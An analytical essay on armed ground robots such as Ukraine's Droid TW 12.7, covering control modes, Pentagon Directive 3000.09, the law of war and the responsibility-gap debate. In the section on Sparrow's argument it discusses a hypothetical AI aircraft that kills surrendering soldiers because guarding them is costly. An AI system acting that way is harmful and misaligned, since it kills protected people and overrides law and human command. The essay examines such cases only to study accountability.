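# Armed Ground Robots Beside Soldiers: Responsibility, Trust and Human Control

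## What an armed ground robot is and who fires its weapon

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle or legged machine that carries a weapon. Armies usually call the vehicles unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs. The idea goes back at least to the First World War, when the French army deployed a remote-controlled vehicle called the Schneider Crocodile (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*). In the war between Russia and Ukraine, UGVs first became common for carrying supplies to isolated positions and bringing back the wounded. Both armies still use them this way, but Ukrainian units have also put machine guns on some UGVs and use these armed vehicles to hold ground and to attack.

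Infantry who fight next to an armed ground robot face questions about who is responsible for its fire, how far to trust it and how much of its work a human must control. The answers depend largely on who aims and fires the gun. A human operator does both remotely on nearly all the armed ground robots known to have been used in combat up to 2026.

### The machine: the Droid TW 12.7

The Droid TW 12.7, built by the Ukrainian company DevDroid, is a good example because Ukrainian troops use it in combat and several parties have published its specifications. Its tracked chassis is small enough to ride in the bed of a pickup truck. A motorised turret on top carries an M2 Browning, a 12.7 mm heavy machine gun designed in the United States at the end of the First World War. The gun weighs 84 pounds (38 kg) without ammunition or a tripod. Oleg Fedoryshyn, DevDroid's director of research and development,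 gives that weight as a reason to put it on a robot, and he guesses that perhaps 90% of Droid TWs carry one, according to News Anyway.

The operator sees through three cameras: a daytime camera, a wide-angle camera for the ground directly ahead and a thermal imager, which shows warm bodies in the dark. The pictures and commands travel over a radio link, and units can add a mobile-phone connection, a mesh network (in which radios relay each other's signals) or a Starlink satellite terminal. The operator controls the robot with a tablet or a gamepad. In Verkkouutiset's *Robotti piti kiinni etulinjan asemista yli 40 päivää*, a Ukrainian officer known as Makar says his unit uses PlayStation 5 controllers and that soldiers need very little training to drive and shoot. He thinks the hard part is planning the mission.

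The published figures do not all agree. Spetstechnoexport's *Droid TW-12.7*, an arms exporter's data sheet, gives an effective range of 1 km for the gun, a top speed of 7 km/h (a brisk walk) and a travel range of up to 25 km. DevDroid's figures, in dev.ua's *The Droid TW 12.7 robotic complex was the first in Ukraine*, are 15 km of travel, 300 rounds of ammunition and a price of $26,000 to $29,000. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Droid TW* also gives the gun a range of 1 km, but lists 480 to 1,000 rounds, depending on configuration. It also covers a version with a lighter 7.62 mm gun, which may explain some of the difference.

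Sources disagree most about how far the operator can be from the gun. The exporter gives a distance of 5 km. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps described an operation with the operator about 10 km away. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* gives a maximum of 15 miles (24 km). The type of link probably explains most of the difference, since a ground radio signal weakens with distance and a satellite connection does not. All of these figures come from people who make, sell, buy or use the robot, so they are best read as claims about good conditions.

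### One shot, step by step

A shot from a robot like the Droid takes six steps.

1. **Detect.** Someone or something notices movement. In the operation that the 3rd Army Corps spokesperson described, aerial drones watched the ground and passed on what they saw in real time. The robot's software can help too. Yurii Poritskyi, DevDroid's chief executive, told Militarnyi, in *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*, that one mode alerts the operator when any object in the picture moves and another looks specifically for people.
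2. **Identify.** The operator works out what the moving thing is: an enemy soldier, a friendly one, a civilian or a dog. DevDroid trained its software on combat footage and claims that it helps to tell hostile soldiers from other objects, as NextGen Defense reports. The same outlet gives 700 m, in ideal conditions, as the distance at which the thermal imager can spot a human. The gun reaches 1 km. And a human shape is much easier to recognise than a human's side or intentions.
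3. **Decide.** A person weighs what is on the screen against orders and the law, and chooses whether to fire.
4. **Aim.** The operator steers the turret by hand or lets the software hold the gun on the target, while a ballistic module works out corrections. Delay in the video matters here. In Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots*, a US Army engineer named Testa sets a quarter of a second as the most his team will accept, because people begin to notice the lag at about that point. A man running at four metres a second covers a metre in that time.
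5. **Fire.** The operator presses a button, and the command crosses the link to the gun.
6. **Check.** The operator looks again, through the robot's cameras or a drone's, to see who has fallen, who is fleeing and who has given up. Any further burst needs a new decision.

"The operator" may be several people. *Wingman first step toward weaponized robotics*, from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes an earlier US Army project called Wingman in which five soldiers sat in a command vehicle. One drove the robot and another worked its weapon.

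### Four modes of control

Kinds of armed robot differ in how many of those steps a human performs. Under remote control, a human aims the weapon and fires it over the link. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets itself, but it engages only those a human has selected. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. An autonomous weapon is supervised if a human watches its attacks and can stop them.

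| Step | Remote-controlled | Semi-autonomous | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Human, perhaps after a software alert | Software or human | Software | Software |
| Identify | Human | Software suggests, human confirms | Software, with a human watching | Software |
| Decide | Human | Human | Software, unless a human objects | Software |
| Aim | Human | Software | Software | Software |
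| Fire | Human | Human or software, at the target the human chose | Software, unless a human stops it | Software |
| Check | Human | Human | Software, with a human watching | Software, or a human afterwards |

The last three definitions follow the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may control the "timing of when to fire", provided the operator chooses the target. The operator may choose a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, but choosing a general class of targets does not count. A weapon that fires at any tank it detects is therefore autonomous, even if an officer approved tanks as targets beforehand.

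Many writers instead distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, from a human "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to supervised ones. It also points out that engineering alone does not determine the mode. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive says an operator must still approve each strike. The same hardware could work in another mode if its owner changed the orders or the settings. Similarly, the Droid TW is remote-controlled when an operator steers the turret, but comes close to semi-autonomous when its automatic targeting is switched on.

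The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it leaves undefined. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does, as Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles are exempt only if they attack equipment, so a robot that selected people as targets by itself would need this approval unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waived the review. Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activation. Just Security reports that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so the text may soon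 change.

Most armed ground robots in use today are remote-controlled, according to the available accounts, though no public register of them exists. Leicester (2024) found that human operators control both the Ukrainian Lyut, a small vehicle with a machine gun, and the Israeli Guardium, which has patrolled the Gaza border. The Guardium has some autonomy in its other functions, but its users restrict any independent use of lethal force. Two and a half years later, Noone describes Ukraine's armed robots as dependent on a reliable link to their operators and says full autonomy is still to come.

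Autonomy is further along in aerial weapons. In 2025 Russia fielded the V2U, a flying munition that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. On the ground, even good machine vision fails in broken terrain. But armies have a strong reason to keep trying, because jamming can cut the link to a remote-controlled gun and make it useless. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Noone that he expects the Ukrainians to "probably crack the problem at scale".

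### Three figures at a road junction

Suppose a squad is holding a road junction at night beside a robot armed with a heavy machine gun. Three people come up the road, and at some point one of them raises his hands.

Three rules from the law of war apply here, along with the army's own orders. *Distinction* is the duty to attack only military targets, which here means finding out whether the three are soldiers or villagers. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, which matters at the junction if a family is sheltering in the house behind the road. A person is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, once he is a captive, is too badly hurt to fight or has clearly shown that he surrenders. Nobody may then attack him unless he attempts a hostile act or tries to escape. *Rules of engagement* are the army's orders on when, where and against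 whom its members may use force. They may be stricter than the law, for example by requiring a shouted challenge first.

So if the man with raised hands means to surrender, he is protected from that moment, but his two companions may still be lawful targets. Three Russian soldiers did surrender to a Ukrainian UGV near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

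The operator of a remote-controlled robot decides whether to fire. He sees three warm shapes on a thermal image, perhaps from several kilometres away, and has to notice that one of them has raised his arms. The soldiers at the junction may hear the man shouting and can radio the operator, but they do not control the weapon.

With a semi-autonomous robot, the operator still decides, but earlier. He marks the three figures, and the software tracks them and perhaps times the burst. If the man raises his hands after the marking, his life depends on the operator noticing and cancelling in time. On a plain reading of the American definition, the operator could mark these three people as a group, but not "anyone who comes up this road tonight".

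Under supervised autonomy, the software picks the targets and the gun fires unless the operator stops it. An operator who is distracted, or whose screen has frozen, in effect lets the attack go ahead. A large part of the dispute over "meaningful human control" is about how well people perform this role.

If the robot is fully autonomous, no human decides whether to fire at this man. The last human decision was to activate the weapon, possibly hours before he appeared, and his survival depends on whether the software can recognise a surrender. Sari (2026) argues that this is a legal problem because the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person selected for attack, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon.

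### Why a ground robot is different from a drone

Soldiers have worked under armed drones for years, but a ground robot stays in the infantry's position instead of passing overhead and leaving. According to LBC, the Droid went back only about every two days for maintenance and ammunition. A ground robot also shares the squad's fields of fire, the ground each weapon covers. A machine gun on a low chassis shoots roughly level with the ground, at the height of a man, and a soldier who crawls forward to fetch a wounded friend may crawl into its path. At the junction, every member of the squad needs to know where the gun can point and whether the operator knows where they are.

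Movement is also a hazard. A Mr Davis explains in LBC's *Unmanned robots with AI grenade launchers could change battlefield* that a ground vehicle has to get round trees, ditches and buildings without endangering nearby troops, whereas a drone can drift a little off course in open air without harm. A Ukrainian official quoted by Washington Technology calls it a misconception that any drone pilot can sit down and run a ground robot's mission.

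The soldiers dug in beside the robot are also exposed to enemy fire, while its operator is not. Makar, who commands the company that operated the Droid, told reporters that the Russians never realized an uncrewed vehicle was in the position facing them. An enemy who doesn't realize this will shell the position as he would any machine-gun nest.

Armies and manufacturers often call an armed ground robot a teammate. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) uses the phrase "resilient ally". In the modest sense, "teammate" means that the robot has a place in the squad's plan. The squad leader assigns its gun a sector, and the others position themselves expecting its fire to cover it. The word is open to dispute because it also suggests that the robot, like a human teammate, takes risks for the others, can refuse an unlawful order and can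 answer for what it did. A remote-controlled gun can do none of these things, and the squad may never have met the operator who fires it.

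## The view that the commander answers for the robot as for any weapon

Many officers hold that whoever orders or authorises an armed robot's use answers for what it does, just as they would for an artillery barrage or a minefield. Estonian officers have taken this position in interviews, and it is close to official policy in much of the West. NATO's principles for military AI include the phrase "clear human responsibility shall apply", as The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes. A Pentagon official asked about AI in American targeting said that commanders stay in charge of every decision, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

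Soldiers have long used weapons they can't control once fired or laid. A gunner cannot call back a shell, and a mine can lie in a field for months and then go off under a child as readily as under a soldier. If a child sets it off, people ask who laid it, what he knew about who walks there and whether he fenced it off. Holders of this view would ask the same questions about a robot. The operator of a remote-controlled gun has more control than the man who laid the mine, because he can hold his fire until the last second. The commander of an autonomous gun has less control at the moment of firing, so he has to decide more beforehand. On this view, if he can't tell what the gun will do at a certain road junction, he shouldn't put it there, and his ignorance doesn't excuse him if he does.

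A practical argument also supports this view. An officer who knows he will answer for a robot has good reason to ask awkward questions before he accepts it, and he would have less reason if he could later blame the software. Armed robots differ less from older equipment than the word "robot" suggests. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, expects armies to add AI to the systems they already own. The Droid, a Browning machine gun on tracks with optional targeting software, fits that description.

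Nalin and Tripodi (2023), in *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process*, extend the view to autonomous weapons. Nalin is an Italian infantry battalion commander and Tripodi teaches ethics at the US Marine Corps University. They want armies to classify AI systems by the missions each one suits. A chain of command that deliberately uses the wrong system would then be responsible for an unethical outcome. If it uses the right system and the result is still bad, they would treat the machine's decision like a human decision made in good faith. They generally hold the chain of command responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, except in the case of a clear, unpredictable technical failure.

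### The law at the road junction

Most of the relevant law is in two treaties. Additional Protocol I (1977) supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs how armies fight. The Rome Statute (1998) created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try. The United States has ratified neither, though it accepts many of their rules as customary law. Ukraine has ratified both, but when it joined the court in January 2025 it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Russia is not a member of the court.

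In the earlier example of the squad at the junction, three figures come up the road at night, and one of them raises his hands. A family is asleep in the house behind them. A company commander placed the robot at the junction, and an operator several kilometres away controls its gun.

Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions in attack, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. So the company commander has to find out whether villagers use the road after dark and whether anyone still lives in the house. The operator has to look properly before he fires. If a soldier at the junction can shout a challenge without much danger, the operator may have to wait for the answer. The word "feasible"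 allows for the pressures of a fight, and a court would judge both men on what they could have known that night.

If the robot is autonomous, the commander does nearly all of this work before switching it on. He can restrict the gun to a narrow arc, to certain hours or to a road that he knows the villagers have left. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target before knowing who it will be. A defender of the view can accept this and reply that a commander who cannot take the precautions the law requires may not switch the robot on, and answers for it if he does. This reply preserves the view but rules out some of the uses that make autonomy attractive.

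**Direct liability.** Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is criminally responsible for a crime that he commits or orders. If the company commander sees the raised hands on his own screen and tells the operator to kill all three men anyway, he is liable for the order and the operator for the killing. If a commander knows that villagers use the road, his order to shoot anyone on it is criminal whether riflemen or a robot's operator carry it out.

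This rule applies even without a human subordinate. A commander who sets an autonomous gun to fire at everything that moves, knowing that only villagers are nearby, has attacked civilians himself, because the gun is his instrument, as a time bomb would be. Critics of the view sometimes overlook how many cases this covers.

**Command responsibility.** A commander can also be guilty of crimes that he never ordered. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes him liable if four things are true:

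1. Forces under his effective control committed a crime.
2. He knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to commit it.
3. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop it, or to report it for investigation.
4. The crime resulted from his failure to control those forces properly.

Suppose the operator who shoots the man with raised hands did the same on two earlier nights, and the company commander watched the recordings and left him at the controls. All four elements are then present. The recordings also make it harder for a commander to deny knowledge than after a rifle fight in the dark. The squad leader at the junction lacks effective control if the operator belongs to another unit, because he can't give the operator orders or punish him, even if he was ten metres from the gun.

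**State responsibility.** Under Article 91 of the protocol, a state answers for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for breaking the rules where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that any individual had a guilty mind. If the army skipped the precautions and the robot killed the family in the house, the state is responsible even if no court could convict the operator or his commander. This part of the law fits autonomous weapons best, since it doesn't matter whether the mistake came from a soldier or his equipment. But it still requires a breach, and a civilian death in a lawful attack is not one. The claim also normally belongs to the victims' government, which may have little interest in pursuing it for one family.

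Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A heavy machine gun raises no difficulty by itself, but the robot's cameras and its link to the operator are harder to review. A robot like the Droid can shoot farther than its thermal imager can make out a human, so a careful reviewer might forbid the operator to fire at long range at night while relying only on the robot's own picture. New targeting software could change the conclusion and require another review. States do not have to publish these reviews, so the squad and the villagers have to take them on trust.

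### What the Pentagon requires

The most detailed public rules of this kind are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once activated, even under supervision. Its rules closely match the view that the commander answers for the weapon. They require everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war, and the directive repeats the Pentagon's principle that personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.

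The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has not changed since the directive was first issued in 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. CNAS (2023), an American think tank, describes the phrase as a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks. Britain's wording, "context-appropriate human involvement", is no more exact. A flexible standard makes sense for a department that buys both missile defences and machine-gun robots, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether a particular commander fell short.

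The testing rules are firmer. They cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones:

- Engineers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or go back to the operator for instructions.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
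- The armed services must certify that operators have had the training to exercise judgment over the use of force.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior review. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. At this stage, the officials check the test results, the training and the final legal review, and confirm that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the place of use requires repeating the process.

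The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

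If the robot at the junction left every choice of target to its operator, it would therefore need testing but no senior review. Under the third exemption, it could also shoot down a drone diving at it while an operator supervised, but it could not pick out the three men on the road by itself. Its makers could not avoid review by promising that soldiers would normally use the semi-autonomous mode, because a weapon designed to work in both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

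Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of this works. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The Emerging Technology Observatory summarises a congressional measure to make the Pentagon report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, with the reasons for it and its expected duration.

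The directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update and calls for a review every year. It asks for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but doesn't specify which current rules should go. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, which puts the 90-day deadline at 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early October, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. An unpublished revision is still possible. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, and the new text anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, as NDTV reports.

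On 1 October 2026 the Army's acting secretary ordered it to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and other autonomous systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The guidance does not say that these vehicles will choose their own targets. If some of them do, the view that the commander answers for the robot as for any weapon will be much harder to apply to them than to a remote-controlled gun.

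### When nobody meant it to happen

The view works well for remotely controlled robots, because a human decides to fire, other humans put him in that position, and the ordinary rules apply to all of them. It is harder to defend when the robot itself picks the wrong target.

Command responsibility is then much less useful than its name suggests. States developed the rule for human subordinates who commit crimes, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires a crime by the commander's forces. A robot has no intentions and so commits no crime. If its software misreads the surrendering man's raised arms as aiming a weapon, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could answer. Article 22 of the Statute forbids extending the definition of a crime by analogy, and a court would probably be just as wary of stretching the rules on liability by treating the robot as a soldier. The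 doctrine still covers the people around the robot, such as a technician who knowingly disables a safeguard.

Direct liability requires a guilty mind, though not a subordinate. Article 30 of the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to bring about the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. If the company commander used an approved robot, limited its arc and hours, and had good reason to think the road was empty of civilians, he is not a war criminal if it kills a villager because of a fault that no test had revealed. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander approves a drone swarm's strike on a particular tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm hunts them down one by one and breaks the law in doing so, it is unclear whether command responsibility covers the officer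 who approved the strike on the original formation.

The hidden fault does not much trouble defenders of the view, because a shell with a defective fuse can also fall short and kill a villager, and people call that an accident. Nalin and Tripodi allow this exception. The comparison is fair for rare mechanical failures, but less convincing for software that learns from examples. Schraagen points out that humans can't follow how large neural networks reach their results, and that small changes to an image can fool the networks. A commander who relies on such a network knows that it will sometimes be wrong, but not when. The directive accepts some of this risk. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and says that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

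The view therefore depends on whether the law can punish a commander for taking a bad risk. If tests show that the software mistakes one villager in fifty for a soldier, a commander who knows this and switches the robot on beside an inhabited village is reckless. He doesn't want anyone to die, but he sees a serious risk and takes it without good reason. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo, and held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as a wilful one. On that reasoning the commander could be guilty of a war crime. The International Criminal Court requires more for a conviction. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, its appeal judges read "in the ordinary course of events" in the court's statute as virtual certainty, and one chance in fifty is far below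 that. The commander could also point out that senior officials had seen the same test results and approved the robot.

Negligence is even harder to punish as a war crime. A negligent commander doesn't notice the risk, perhaps because he didn't read the test report. The tribunal in the Galić case said that negligence was not enough. The "should have known" standard in Article 28 comes close to negligence, but it applies only to crimes by a commander's forces, and the robot has committed none. The strictest standard that international criminal law sets for commanders therefore doesn't apply when an autonomous robot replaces the soldier who would have committed the crime.

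National law goes further. An American court martial can convict an officer of dereliction of duty for simple negligence, and of involuntary manslaughter if his culpable negligence kills someone. A commander who sent out a robot without reading its test report could face the first charge, and perhaps the second. But his own army decides whether to prosecute, and armies have tended to be lenient about mistakes in combat. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistaking it for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. Military investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of war and the rules of engagement, but decided that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

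## The view that an armed robot can leave no one to blame

Officers who say that the commander answers for the robot assume that some human always deserves the blame for a wrongful death. Some philosophers disagree, because they think a machine that chooses its own targets could kill someone wrongly even though every human involved had taken reasonable care, so that blaming any of them would be unfair. They call this a responsibility gap. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this gap gives armies a decisive reason not to use these weapons.

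### Where the idea comes from

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To control an outcome, a person must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual gives the operator this control by describing what the machine will do. She is responsible for the results if she follows the manual, but the maker is responsible if the machine does something the manual doesn't describe.

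Matthias then imagines a NASA technician driving a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is to blame and that society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, learning from video of the ground it has already crossed, and again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that caused the fall, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method, while the vehicle steered by what it had learned after landing.

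Some machines learn by trial and error while they work, so Matthias regards their errors as a normal part of how they operate. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap. He told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

### Sparrow's argument

A lost Mars vehicle only costs money. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't mistaken them for a threat. It understands the situation and kills them anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should face it here, and his argument runs as follows:

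1. An army can fight justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians.
2. It is therefore unethical to use a weapon whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills.
3. If an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be a war crime, the candidates for blame are the programmer, the commander and the machine.
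4. The programmer is not responsible, because he may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and because he can't predict or control the choices of a truly autonomous machine.
5. The commander is not responsible, because his orders influence the machine's choice of target but don't determine it.
6. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
7. Nobody is responsible, so it is unethical to use the weapon.

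Sparrow supports the first premise with an argument about respect. He thinks that an army treats its enemies like vermin if it kills them and nobody accepts responsibility, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also makes the practical point that courts can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that routinely cause such deaths, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason. Those who hold the commander responsible draw the opposite lesson from mines, which they use as their model.

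Suppose the robot at the road junction is fully autonomous and kills the man with raised hands. Its programmer had warned the army that the software sometimes misses a surrender in the dark, and the army bought it anyway. Sparrow would excuse the programmer. Even without the warning, he would excuse the programmer if the machine had learned enough on its own, just as people don't blame parents for what their children do after leaving home.

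Sparrow considers the company commander's responsibility more carefully. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same rule could cover a robot that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks a robot that really chooses its targets is different, and that punishing the commander becomes less fair as the robot's autonomy increases.

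The army could dismantle the robot, but Sparrow doesn't think this would be punishment. On his account, punishment requires an offender that can suffer, and whose suffering would make people feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of a soldier.

Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander doesn't fully control him, but he doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

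### Is the commander really blameless?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers to argue against Sparrow. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings that followed, because it is negligent to arm someone who lacks the skill and moral understanding to use a weapon, and people are responsible for the results of their negligence. They would say the same of an army that arms a robot that is not quite competent enough.

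Sparrow had anticipated part of this. He wrote that assigning responsibility to the commanding officer seems to be the only possible solution, but that it risks punishing him for things he could not control. Both sides could blame a commander for switching on a robot that he knows can't recognise a surrender. The harder case is a commander who took every reasonable precaution.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that this commander has more control than Sparrow allows. He says a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about if given, and the outcome would not occur if the order were not given. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

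Himmelreich thinks that controlling the risk of harm is enough to make the commander at least partly responsible for the harm. At the junction, the commander doesn't control whether the robot kills this particular man, because he could give the same order on a similar night and the man might live. But he does control the risk. Suppose the robot wrongly fires at one in fifty of the people who come up the road. If the commander switches it on, everyone who uses the road that night faces that risk, and if he leaves it off, nobody does.

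Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* (2016) suggests an answer. He writes that a machine that is not a full moral agent might still have enough agency, or an imitation of it, to interfere with the link between a human's intention and the killing. A critic could also say that responsibility for a risk is different from responsibility for a death. Two drunk drivers may take the same risk, but people usually blame the one who hits a child more than the one who gets home safely.

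Himmelreich limits his reply in two further ways. He sets aside the question of what the commander knew, which matters if the manufacturer hid bad test results. He also says that responsibility need not mean blame, and may only mean that the commander has to explain himself and perhaps apologise. An explanation would give the dead man's relatives part of what Sparrow thinks they deserve, but it wouldn't give them anyone to put on trial.

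Soldiers may find a comparison with dogs more natural. *Principles into Practice*, teaching material on military ethics, takes it from Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* A dog makes its own decisions, but its owner can still be responsible for what it does. The comparison fits an officer who knows how his robot behaves and has decided where to use it. It is less helpful if a robot with a good record does something nobody could have expected, because people also blame an owner less when a dog that has always been gentle bites without warning.

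### Does someone have to be to blame?

Simpson and Müller also reject Sparrow's first premise. Engineers design a bridge to meet a required standard of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*, rather than to survive every possible flood. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete or a lorry driver ignored the weight limit, that person is to blame. But if the bridge meets its standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, there may be nobody to blame for any deaths.

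Simpson and Müller would divide responsibility for a robot in a similar way. Governments would set its tolerance level, engineers would build it to that level, and commanders would use it only within the approved limits. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Some wrongful deaths could still occur even if everyone did their job. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody would be to blame for those deaths, and call this a "blameworthiness gap". The state might still owe the victims' families compensation, as a drug company may owe compensation to a patient harmed by a properly licensed medicine.

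They set two conditions for accepting such deaths. A force that includes robots must be less likely than an all-human force to wrongly kill a given civilian, and its risk of doing so must be as low as technology can feasibly make it.

For example, suppose riflemen guarding the junction for a year would wrongly kill two of the 1,000 villagers nearby, while the robot would kill one. Then *r*₁ is 0.2% and *r*₂ is 0.1%, so the robot passes the first condition. It fails the second if engineers could feasibly halve its error rate. Simpson and Müller think the villagers could reasonably accept the robot, even though they never agreed to it, because the human alternative is more dangerous. They compare the robot to a dam that might burst but makes the people below it safer from floods.

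This is a good reply if somebody can measure the two risks. Simpson and Müller admit that it is a "deep and difficult question" whether robots would be safer than humans. Their most obvious examples are air combat, underwater warfare, space and nearly uninhabited land, where civilians are rare or easy to identify. A road beside an inhabited house is a much harder case. One death at the junction wouldn't show whether the robot met its standard, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a medicine causes them too often. The army would need figures from many robots over many nights, and it might not have them during a war.

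Sparrow could object that a tolerated failure rate isn't like the accidents he excuses, because officials would have decided in advance that a certain number of villagers may die with nobody to blame. But governments make the same kind of decision about bridges and medicines. Sparrow's second premise also concerns weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. If careless programmers, testers or commanders caused most of a robot's wrongful killings, the few for which nobody was to blame would not be enough to condemn the robot.

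### Could an army assign the blame in advance?

Patrick Taylor Smith, writing from the US Naval Academy, accepts that the responsibility gap is a serious problem but thinks institutions can close it. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Smith, 2022) describes a robot clearing a room ahead of soldiers. It classifies a person inside as a combatant in a split second and kills him. The commander couldn't have processed the robot's sensor data in time to intervene. Smith thinks it would be unfair to place the whole burden on the commander, and equally unacceptable to excuse everyone.

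Smith begins his solution by separating the ways societies hold people accountable. The manufacturer could pay the victims' families, the commander could lose his chance of promotion, and other people could face criminal charges or public disgrace. To divide accountability fairly, Smith borrows a test from the philosopher John Rawls. The people writing the rules should imagine that they don't know whether they will be a general, a company executive or a young lieutenant with the robot. Nobody in that position would write rules that put all the blame on the lieutenant.

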